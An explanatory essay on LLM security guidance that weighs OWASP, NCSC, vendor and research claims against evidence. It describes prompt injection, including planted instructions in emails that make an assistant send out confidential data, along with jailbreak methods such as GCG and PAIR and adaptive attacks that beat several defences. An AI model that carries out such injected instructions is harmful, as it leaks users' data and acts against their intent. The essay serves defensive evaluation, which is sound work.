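# Security claims in guidance on large language model safety, and the evidence behind them

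## The attacks, the defences and the documents that recommend them

A large language model is a program that takes a text and generates a continuation of it. Companies build chatbots, search tools, coding assistants and email software on such models. All of these products are open to attacks in which somebody writes a text that makes the model behave in a way its developer or user did not intend. Volunteers, software vendors, model makers and government agencies publish guidance for developers on protecting against these attacks, from ranked lists of risks to sample code. The evidence for the measures they recommend is uneven, and researchers who tried to break a particular measure have often succeeded.

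### How an application assembles what the model reads

An email assistant, for example, might read a user's messages and send replies. Its developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that define the assistant's task and describe a tool for sending mail. When the user asks for a summary of the two latest emails, the application fetches them, joins them to the system prompt and the request, and passes the result to the model as one text.

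Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a page of documentation for a widely used software library, describes the joining in detail. The developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the standing instructions, "user" for what the person types, and "assistant" for the model's own replies. A template turns the list into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, usually with special tokens marking where each message begins and ends. Two chat models built from the same base model can use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. The markers are a convention that a model learns in training, and they do not stop a sentence in an email from influencing the output just as a sentence from the developer can.

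An attack can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can call tools, for example to send email or change files. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's request. It may fetch documents from a database, and may write out some reasoning, before it generates a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the same text, where it shapes the next call. In the email assistant, one call fetches the inbox and a later one may send a reply.

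Wang and colleagues treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, and tool results as untrusted because the agent does not fully control the environment they come from. With email, for example, anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the model.

### Who attacks whom

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The term covers any text that makes a model act against the intent of its developer or user. The user types this text in a direct injection, while in an indirect injection it arrives in a web page, email, document or tool result. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on real applications. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets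 a model to produce what its developer has forbidden.

| Attack | Who writes the text | What it could look like in the email assistant | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The user gets the assistant to draft a threatening letter that its developer has forbidden | Whoever the forbidden content is used against; the developer's reputation |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The user gets the assistant to reveal its system prompt | Mainly the developer or the company that runs the assistant |
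| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | A stranger's email makes the assistant send out a confidential figure from another email | Mainly the user |

Documents define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently, so a figure for "resistance to prompt injection" may concern attacks by the user in one document and attacks by a third party in another. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by victim: in a jailbreak, the user acts against the model's designer, usually to obtain content harmful to the public, while in a prompt injection, a third party acts against the user, whose data or files are at stake. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community organisation that publishes free security guidance, has used more than one definition. An earlier edition of its risk list equated direct injection with jailbreaking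 (*LLM01*), while its *Input threats* defines a jailbreak as only the kind of direct injection that aims to defeat a model's safety training. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate techniques that attackers can combine.

OWASP says that a direct injection normally affects only the attacker, who receives the output. But its own examples suggest that it can affect others too. They include a chatbot that embarrasses the company behind it, replies that may legally bind a company, and a request for police officers' home addresses.

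Indirect injection is the main danger for the email assistant, and researchers have studied a very similar case. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest built around a simulated assistant with a tool for sending mail. A simulated user asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about a topic. Participants could submit only the subject and body of one email. They never saw the model's answer, but they learned which objectives they had met. A winning email had to be among those the assistant retrieved, get past the defences, and make the assistant call the tool with the right recipient and content. At the hardest level, it had to make the assistant send a profit forecast from a different email. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts.

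One of the successful emails read like a note from a harried colleague who needed a confirmation sent and promised pizza and beer in return. It contained no technical trick. This fits OpenAI's experience, reported in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception that fraudsters use on people.

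Such attacks also exist outside contests. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite CVE-2025-32711, a public vulnerability record that Microsoft issued for an injection by email. *Stealing emails via prompt injections* (Heinzelmann and Port, 2025) examined a commercial email client that adds a chat assistant to a Google Mail account, and found that working instructions could be hidden in an email's formatting code. By autumn 2026 criminals were trying the method too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

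### The families of defence

Nasr and colleagues sort the defences they tested into four families: additions to the prompt, training, filters, and checks that depend on a secret. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) adds a fifth family, which works on the system around the model.

The easiest defence is to add words to the prompt. With Spotlighting, the application puts the emails between markers, replaces the spaces in them with a short random string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the emails to keep the model on that task.

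Training changes the model itself, and usually only the model's maker can do it. Methods such as StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model on examples of injected instructions until it gives them less weight. OpenAI's *Instruction hierarchy challenge* describes a related approach, in which the model trains on tasks with conflicting instructions and learns to rank them by how much it should trust their source. The ranking is company policy. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each have a level of authority.

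A guardrail is a separate filter or classifier that checks what goes into or comes out of a model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, separates checks on the input, before the model runs, from checks on the output, before anybody receives it. Some guardrails are small classifiers trained on known attacks; others are language models instructed to look for injections. In the email assistant, a guardrail would scan each incoming message and withhold the suspicious ones. Ordinary business mail is full of requests, so a strict filter will block some of it. The share of harmless inputs that a guardrail blocks is its false positive rate.

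Hidden checks rely on something the attacker does not know. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model does not repeat the word. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent tries to send the same message in both runs, the instruction to send it probably came from a tool result, such as an email, and not from the user.

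The remaining defences leave the model unchanged and limit what the system may do. OWASP advises that an email summariser should only be able to read mail. If it must also send the summary, the user should first review the text and the recipients. Systems such as CaMeL and IPIGuard fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, so that an email cannot redirect it. David C passes on a simpler rule, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to send mail from the user's account, because the stranger has no right to do so.

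Prompt additions, training, filters and hidden checks are probabilistic defences, which make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out. A deterministic defence is a rule that ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs, such as denying a tool call. Human approval falls between the two. Code can hold back every outgoing message until the user agrees to it, but the user still has to notice any harmful ones, and OWASP observes that people soon tire of approving actions when most are harmless.

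### The documents and what each is for

The best-known guidance is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a community list of the risks that security teams should worry about first. OWASP (2026) reports that hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 edition, that its makers compared their judgement with data on thousands of real incidents, and that readers downloaded it more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours. Expert opinion still strongly influenced the ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place although few recorded incidents involve it.

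OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* is for programmers who need to write code now. It starts with how a typical vulnerable application joins its texts together, which a programmer can change.

Reference documentation comes from vendors and explains how to build on their platforms. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* is a good example. It lists ten probabilistic and deterministic measures, advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed, and warns of added complexity, reduced speed and false positives. It also says that layered defences "significantly reduce the likelihood" of a successful attack, but gives no test results for any of the ten measures.

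Companies publish product announcements and blogs at least partly to sell their products. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, Meiri (2026) explains the new list on the website of Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, and presents Akamai's own firewall for AI among the key takeaways. Such an article may be entirely accurate and still give the impression that the product addresses the risks on the list.

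The safety reports that model makers publish when they release a model contain measurements of the model rather than of the applications developers deploy. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports better resistance to direct injection in OpenAI's tests, and advises developers to test their connectors, file uploads and browsing tools as well.

Government advisers have no product to sell and tend to write for the people responsible for the risk. David C, writing for security professionals in December 2025, argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and tells readers to beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop" it.

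### Why "recommended" can sound like "shown to work"

Much of the confusion probably comes from older branches of security, where a recommended measure often eliminates the vulnerability. The standard example is SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The recommended remedy, the parameterised query, sends the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database engine can never interpret that text as a command. David C has noticed that many professionals with a background in web security assume prompt injection works the same way. A reader with that background who finds "mark untrusted content" in a list of measures has some reason to expect an equally strong remedy.

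The publisher's standing adds to the effect. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, one supporter credits the project with resources that "set the industry standard for secure AI", and another calls OWASP the first stop for security teams. The incident data behind the list are an improvement, but OWASP used them to rank risks. How often something goes wrong doesn't show whether a given countermeasure prevents it, and a reader who hears that the list rests on evidence can easily assume that the countermeasures do too. Headings can also mislead. In the earlier edition, OWASP placed its measures under "How to Prevent", but conceded in the paragraph below that no fool-proof prevention exists within the model.

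Advice also tends to lose its conditions when others repeat it. *Prompt Injection Mitigation Resources*, a page in Salesforce's official documentation, consists of links to OWASP, to Salesforce's own tips on writing prompts, and to articles by the training site Learn Prompting on subjects that include the "Sandwich Defense". The page gives no test results for the technique. Nasr and colleagues tested it under the name Prompt Sandwiching. A fixed set of attacks, written without regard to the defence, succeeded in as few as 1% of scenarios. When they optimised their attacks against the defence, the success rate rose above 95%.

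The recommendations may still be right. Nasr and colleagues regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers, and a developer may reasonably adopt a cheap measure that stops only some attacks. The problem arises when the developer of the email assistant relies on a protection that nobody has demonstrated and gives the assistant access to a real inbox and the power to send email. The question for each document is therefore what it leads that developer to believe and what has been tested.

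## What a security guarantee has to state

A security guarantee is a claim that a stated property holds against every attacker in a stated class, under stated assumptions. Written out in full, it has this form:

*For every attacker with goal G, knowledge K, access A and budget B, property P holds, except perhaps with probability ε, given assumptions S.*

G, K, A and B describe the attacker, and P is what the defender wants to protect. Together they make up the threat model.

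### The parts of the sentence

Suppose the developer of the email assistant adds a rule in ordinary code that blocks any outgoing message to an address outside the user's address book. The developer could then guarantee that outsiders who want to read the user's mail cannot make the assistant send a message to an address outside the address book, even if they know exactly how the assistant works and send it any number of emails. This assumes that the rule has no bugs, that every outgoing message passes through it, and that outsiders cannot change the address book. The developer has to state these assumptions along with the rest of the guarantee, because leaving out any part changes the claim.

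| Part | In the example | What a reader could wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (G) | To get the user's mail to an outsider | The rule also prevents false summaries |
| Knowledge (K) | The whole design, including the code | Nothing wrong, until it turns out that the rule worked only while nobody knew about it |
| Access (A) | Sending emails to the user | The rule also stops somebody who has stolen the user's password |
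| Budget (B) | Any number of emails | Nothing wrong, until it turns out that the developer had only ten attempts in mind |
| Property (P) | No message goes to an address outside the address book | The assistant is "secure" in every respect |
| Probability (ε) | Zero | A rare failure is the same as no failure |
| Assumptions (S) | No bugs, no way around the rule, no tampering with the address book | The claim holds whatever else goes wrong |

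The probability ε is zero here because code applies the rule the same way every time. A classifier sometimes fails, so its developer has to say whether ε applies to one attempt or to all the attempts the attacker can make. If each email had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, an attacker who sent a thousand would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Even when stated in full, the guarantee covers less than it may seem to. An email containing injected instructions could still make the assistant send a confidential figure to the wrong colleague, if that colleague is in the address book.

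### What the attacker knows

Security researchers distinguish two main levels of access to a model. With white-box access, attackers have the model itself, including the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a jailbreak method from 2023, uses white-box calculations to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a forbidden request. PAIR, another jailbreak method, needs only black-box access and rewords the request in ordinary language.

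Keeping a model's internals private gives limited protection, because attackers can prepare their text on a public model and then use it on a private one. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) notes that the GCG attack reached success rates of up to 84% on black-box models such as GPT-3.5 with 20 added tokens.

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if everything except the key falls into enemy hands. Kerckhoffs's principle is now a standard rule of security engineering. Engineers following it assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak, employees change jobs, and anyone can buy a commercial product and study it.

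The principle allows secrets that the defender can easily replace. The secret word in DataSentinel, one of the hidden checks described earlier, is allowed because the application can pick a new word at any time. A filter that works only because nobody has found out which phrases it looks for violates the principle, since its owner cannot quickly replace it and an attacker learns something from every message it blocks. A guarantee limited to black-box attackers is still legitimate if it states that limit.

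### Rates, mitigations and promises

A security guarantee covers a stated class of attacks, and a single successful attack from that class refutes it. Most claims in security guidance are not guarantees. For example, "The filter caught 98 of 100 injected emails" is a measured rate. It describes one test, and it remains true even if somebody invents an attack the next day that gets through every time.

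"Marking the emails makes injections less likely to succeed" describes a mitigation. Such a statement may include how much less likely, but it sets no limit on what a determined attacker can do. Microsoft's statement that layered defences "significantly reduce the likelihood" of a successful attack also describes a mitigation. "We update our filters every week" is a promise of effort, which a company can keep even if attackers get past the filters.

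All of these can be honest and useful. A good measured rate may be more useful than a guarantee against attackers who do not exist. The rate becomes an overclaim when the writer describes it as if it were a proof.

### Parameterised queries

The parameterised query, the remedy for SQL injection described earlier, fits the form well. In an online shop that looks up orders by customer name, the command has an empty slot for the name, and the database treats anything put in that slot as a value to compare. David C writes that this holds "regardless of the input". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that code and data can be separated here because SQL has a formal grammar, which lets a program tell which is which.

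The attacker wants the database to run typed text as a command. The attacker may have unlimited knowledge and budget, but can reach the database only through the form on the website. The bound on the attacker's chance of success, ε, is zero. The guarantee assumes that the database software is correct and that the developer used a placeholder for every value from outside.

The property is narrow. Slots can usually hold values but not the names of tables or columns. If the shop stores a customer's text safely but later pastes it into a different command, that text can run as part of the command. A correctly parameterised query will still show one customer's orders to another if the shop never checks who is asking.

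A guarantee helps only where developers apply the measure, and this second assumption failed for years with SQL injection. The attacks date from the 1990s, but David C places their peak around 2010, when many websites still had no protection. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that period. Better defaults eventually made SQL injection rare.

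### Certified defences for language models

Some researchers have tried to give language models guarantees of the same form. Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a procedure that protects against jailbreaks that add tokens to a harmful request. It uses a safety filter that labels a text as harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until it has removed a set maximum of d tokens, for example 20. If the filter labels any of these versions as harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

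The proof is short. Suppose the filter recognises a request P as harmful, and an attacker appends a string α of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the procedure rejects the prompt whatever α contains. For a collection of harmful requests, it follows that

share of attacked requests rejected ≥ share of the original requests that the filter recognises, for every α of length at most d.

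Calculating the right-hand side doesn't require running an attack. Kumar and colleagues tested the filter on harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it recognised 92% of 520 requests. A small trained classifier, based on DistilBERT, recognised all 120 requests in its test set. They call these figures "certified accuracy", a term that covers both the proved inequality and a measured rate. The 92% is the measured rate, and it could change with another collection of requests. Kumar and colleagues warn that the Llama 2 version is ineffective for the other 8%.

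The guarantee also takes more computation as the class of attackers grows. If the added tokens can appear anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try every way of removing up to d tokens. With the small classifier, this took 0.32 seconds per prompt for two tokens and 28 seconds for six. More checks also mean more chances to reject a harmless prompt. With up to 20 tokens removed from the end, the false positive rate was about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with the classifier.

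RandEC, a variant that requires less computation, checks only a random selection of the shortened versions. With 30% of them checked, it detected more than 90% of harmful requests to which GCG had added a suffix. When the classifier checked only the full prompt, 20-token suffixes got every harmful request past it. But RandEC has no certificate, because it may skip the version with exactly the suffix removed.

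The erase-and-check guarantee covers only attacks that add tokens to a text the filter already recognises as harmful, which leaves a large gap by design. It does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, a case Kumar and colleagues leave to future work. It also does not cover the friendly email from a harried colleague that succeeded in the LLMail-Inject contest, unless the filter already recognises a plain request for a confirmation as harmful.

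Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, took a different approach. They noticed that the strings GCG produces are fragile: changing a tenth of the characters often makes the attack fail. SmoothLLM therefore makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. If a single altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, the probability that the defence succeeds is

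Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α at 80% and ten copies, this comes to 99.4%.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change. They call this a simplifying assumption. But attackers choose their own strings, so S in the definition excludes from the class every attacker who finds a string that can still work after k or more characters change.

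Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption with GCG and PAIR on two small open models and concluded that it "rarely holds in practice". The attack success rate fell steadily as they changed more characters, but did not drop to zero. They replaced the assumption with the weaker one that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed. For GCG on Llama 2, changing six characters brought the fitted success rate below 5%, and they calculate that about ten copies would typically be enough for a certified defence rate of 95%. PAIR would require a larger k.

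The new certificate is more believable but guarantees less. Its ε is measured on known attacks, so it applies only to attacks that behave like those, and a new attack method needs a new measurement. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge this, and they also state their assumption that the attacker cannot see the random changes or adapt to them during a run. Keeping the random choices secret is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the defence draws new ones each time.

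Work on certified defences continues with *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026). Both develop the smoothing idea, though the second still describes the field as dominated by empirical methods. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) observes that provable defences often add overhead and make the model less useful. A reader who sees "guaranteed" in a title first needs to know which class of attacks the guarantee covers and what it assumes about them.

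### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a guardrail called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. It is meant to catch wrong answers rather than attacks, but AWS advertises it in the language of guarantees. AWS's preview announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), told customers that such tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". The launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (August 2025), offers "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow business rules, "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), and "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated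 reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026) repeats the 99% figure and contrasts the tool's "mathematical guarantees" with "probabilistic testing".

AWS's technical documentation is more precise. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a company whose full-time employees qualify for parental leave after more than 12 months. An employee writes that they work full-time, have been there for 18 months and want to take leave, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. Language models translate this exchange into logic, with two premises (full-time is true and months of service equal 18) and one claim (the employee is eligible). A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, then confirms that the claim follows from the premises and the company's rule, and returns VALID.

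| Step | What carries it out | Status | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the company's document into logical rules | Language models, with optional human review | Estimated | The rules omit an exception |
| Translate the question and answer into logic | Several language models | Estimated | "2 years" does not become 24 months |
| Check the translated claim against the rules | A solver | Proved | Nothing, if the solver is correct |
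| Act on the result | The customer's application | Depends on the customer's code | The application shows the answer anyway |

AWS warns that the translation "may contain errors" and says the solver's result is correct if the translation is. The product also reports a confidence score, the share of translating models that agree with each other. Agreement is useful evidence that the translation is correct, but models can make the same mistake.

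A VALID result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In the documentation's example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the answer may pass. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* also states that the product does not protect against prompt injection. The product checks whatever text it receives, so if an attacker has planted a false length of service there, the solver will correctly apply the policy to the false figure. AWS advises customers to use its content filters against injections. The checks do not block anything, so the application has to handle each finding.

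*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, measures how well the steps work together. The researchers ran 563 questions and answers about written policies three times each, for 1,689 decisions. Ten of those decisions wrongly approved an answer, so they report 99.4% "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals.

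A cautious system scores well on this measure. A checker that rejected everything would have 100% soundness, and one that approved everything would still have 67%, because two thirds of the answers in the test were valid. Amazon's system approved only 179 answers, and about one in 18 of those approvals was wrong. It approved 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9%. Its accuracy, the share of all its decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

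An and colleagues report all of these figures and acknowledge that a system can raise its soundness by abstaining. They argue that wrong approvals are far worse for regulated companies than wrong rejections, which is reasonable for a chatbot that can pass difficult questions to an employee. They also chose soundness because their customers wanted to know how likely a request is to receive a wrong approval. AWS does not define the 99% in its launch announcement, and An and colleagues do not connect their figures to it. A customer who reads "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" would probably not expect that the system recognised about one correct response in seven in its makers' own test.

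That test used rules that no human had corrected. For one airline's refund policy, several hours of human work raised the share of valid answers recognised from 25% to 45.5% and eliminated wrong approvals, although the test contained only 18 answers that should have been rejected. Neither test included an attacker. The researchers created the wrong answers in the larger test mechanically, for example by removing a condition, and they caution that real models may make different mistakes.

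AWS can therefore defend only a conditional guarantee. If the rules match the company's policy and the translation matches the text, the translated claims in every answer marked VALID follow from the rules. For the product as a whole, there is only a measured rate. The 2025 announcement leaves out both conditions. AWS's later announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), at least says that the quality of the results depends on how well a policy is defined.

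*Position* (2026) would support the stronger wording. It argues that if a sound checker has the final word, the system certifies whatever it accepts, even when a language model did the translating. Its example is the proof checker Lean, which verifies each step a model proposes in a mathematical proof. This works when the theorem is already in formal language, because a badly translated proof fails the check. In Amazon's product, however, language models translate the claim, and if they mistranslate it, the solver may correctly prove a different claim from the one the customer reads. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) claims instead that nobody can reason formally about guardrails that depend on language models. That is too broad for Amazon's product, since its solver step does allow formal reasoning.

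### What the NCSC's argument rules out

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the best-known argument against expecting a complete remedy for prompt injection in December 2025. David C's reasoning has four premises:

1. SQL injection and several other classic vulnerabilities arise when a system handles data as instructions.
2. The lasting remedies work because these systems process data and instructions differently, which allows engineers to enforce the separation. Parameterised queries do so in databases, and some processors tag areas of memory by purpose.
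3. A language model makes no such distinction. It predicts the next token from all the text so far.
4. Detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions and marking the data are all attempts to lay the distinction over a technology that lacks it.

He concludes that there is "a good chance" that developers will never be able to mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

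The first three premises accurately describe older software and current models. The step to the conclusion is less certain, because a model with no built-in distinction might still learn a very good one. But a high success rate is not a guarantee, which would have to cover every text an attacker could write, and neither training nor testing can include them all. David C's wording allows for this uncertainty.

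Two papers from 2026 try to turn such arguments into theorems. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) considers how accurately a model's internal representation of a text can be used to tell whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how far the two sets of representations differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. A TV of 0.98 would mean an error rate of 1%. The overlap is obvious for single words, since "the" has the same representation in a system prompt and in an email. Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains in the later stages of processing, after the model has taken the context into account. The theorem depends on this assumption, which is plausible given how often attacks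 succeed.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They give a computer-checked proof that no such defence can at once be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave all safe prompts unchanged, and make every prompt safe. Each prompt has a danger score, and prompts below a threshold count as safe. Safe prompts can come arbitrarily close to the threshold, so a continuous defence that leaves them all unchanged must also leave some prompt exactly at the threshold unchanged, and that prompt is not safe. Under a further condition on how steeply the danger rises, a region of prompts remains unsafe. The theorem does not apply to filters that block suspicious messages, as many guardrails do, or to training, output checks or human review.

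The NCSC's argument gives strong reasons to doubt any guarantee that a current model will never follow an injected instruction. It does not rule out narrow guarantees, such as the one for erase-and-check, or guarantees for the whole system. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which something outside the model decides which tool calls to allow. David C recommends building such systems. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its privileges, and he calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore focus on ordinary code that limits what a fooled model can do.

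Which guarantees remain possible depends on the property being guaranteed. David C gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction to approve the application. Ordinary code can ensure that the tool only returns a number and cannot invite anyone to an interview, but it cannot ensure that the number reflects the candidate's merits, because the model makes that judgement. David C advises that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

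## What OWASP documents recommend and claim

OWASP's documents on language models have different authors and readers. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, notes that procurement questionnaires and audits cite OWASP's material even at companies with no other link to OWASP. A reader therefore needs to know which attacker a recommended measure is meant to stop and whether OWASP cites evidence that it does. The documents vary widely on both points.

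### The 2025 list

OWASP released the 2025 edition of its Top 10 in November 2024, more than a year before David C made his argument for the NCSC. OWASP begins its advice on prompt injection by acknowledging that "it is unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention", then lists seven measures to reduce the impact.

| Measure | In the email assistant | If an email fools the model anyway |
|---|---|---|
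| Constrain the model's behaviour | The system prompt defines the task and tells the model to ignore attempts to change it | Nothing stands in the way |
| Define and check output formats | Code rejects any reply that does not look like a summary | A harmful reply in the right format passes |
| Filter inputs and outputs | A filter scans emails and replies | The filter may or may not recognise the harmful text |
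| Give the least privilege necessary | The assistant can read mail but has no tool for sending it | The assistant still cannot send anything |
| Require human approval for risky actions | The user confirms each outgoing message | The user has to notice |
| Separate and label external content | The application marks emails as untrusted | Nothing stands in the way |
| Test by simulating attacks | The developer attacks the assistant before release | The test helped only if it found this weakness |

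OWASP does not describe the attacker or cite a test for any of the seven measures. This matters little for least privilege, because an assistant without a tool for sending mail cannot send any, however skilled the attacker is. It matters much more for the system prompt, the filter and the labels, which work only until an attacker finds text that gets past them. A developer cannot tell from the list whether a filter would stop only amateurs or also a professional who has bought a copy of the filter and practised on it. The numbering does not help either, since it puts the system prompt instruction first and least privilege fourth.

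### The 2026 edition and the list for agents

In June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Two months later, OWASP made that view the starting point of the new edition of its LLM Top 10. It tells developers to "[s]top trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" (quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026) and instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this means limiting what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security testing company Citadelo, adds that the document grew from 46 to 122 pages and still includes filtering, but at a lower priority.

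David C gave much the same advice in December 2025. Developers who follow it do not yet have a guarantee, because each must still decide what is important and which rule protects it.

OWASP has an entry on excessive agency, which means that a model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. Citadelo gives the example of an email summariser, which would have too much functionality if it had a tool for sending mail, too many permissions if it could send mail as any user, and too much autonomy if it could send mail without confirmation. According to Respan, OWASP wants privileged calls to pass through a deterministic policy engine that rechecks the intent and arguments of each call. Code can easily check arguments such as the recipient's address, but a fixed rule can rarely determine what the user wanted.

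In places, OWASP does specify what an attacker can do. In an article produced with OWASP, SC Media reports that developers should assume outsiders can discover the system prompt, tool descriptions and other hidden context. The advice applies Kerckhoffs's principle to prompts, so developers should not rely on any of this context as the only control on who may do what.

OWASP also cites sources for attacks. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a Japanese column, quotes an example in which an attacker plants text in an issue tracker or a support ticket. The user's model reads the text and acts with privileges the attacker lacks. OWASP attributes the example to the research company Invariant Labs, among others. Such a source shows that the attack is possible, but a developer choosing a countermeasure needs a test of it.

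ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the OWASP project's leaders believe they can now back their advice on containment with evidence. The evidence is a collection of incidents, with no comparison between systems that follow the advice and systems that don't. The stronger argument for containment is that a rule in code works whatever the model outputs.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, agrees with the advice in principle but told ReversingLabs that he expects the industry to respond with more and more gates and approval steps. He would prefer systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. This could work well for reversible mistakes, but quick detection comes too late if the assistant has already emailed a confidential figure to a stranger.

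Some of the people behind the list also have commercial interests. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...*, notes that Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. The sponsors OWASP announced with the new edition include companies that sell AI security. But several of Wilson's recommendations, such as read-only tools and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, do not require buying a product.

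OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* names goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents among the risks on this list. The LLM list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. An email assistant that can send mail falls under both, and OWASP advises reading the two together. An attack classed as prompt injection in the LLM list may appear as goal hijacking or tool misuse in the agentic list.

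### The AI Exchange

OWASP's *AI Exchange* is a separate and much larger guide, with 384 pages of advice on securing all kinds of AI systems. Its entries on individual measures include passages on how much the measure reduces the risk and on its limitations.

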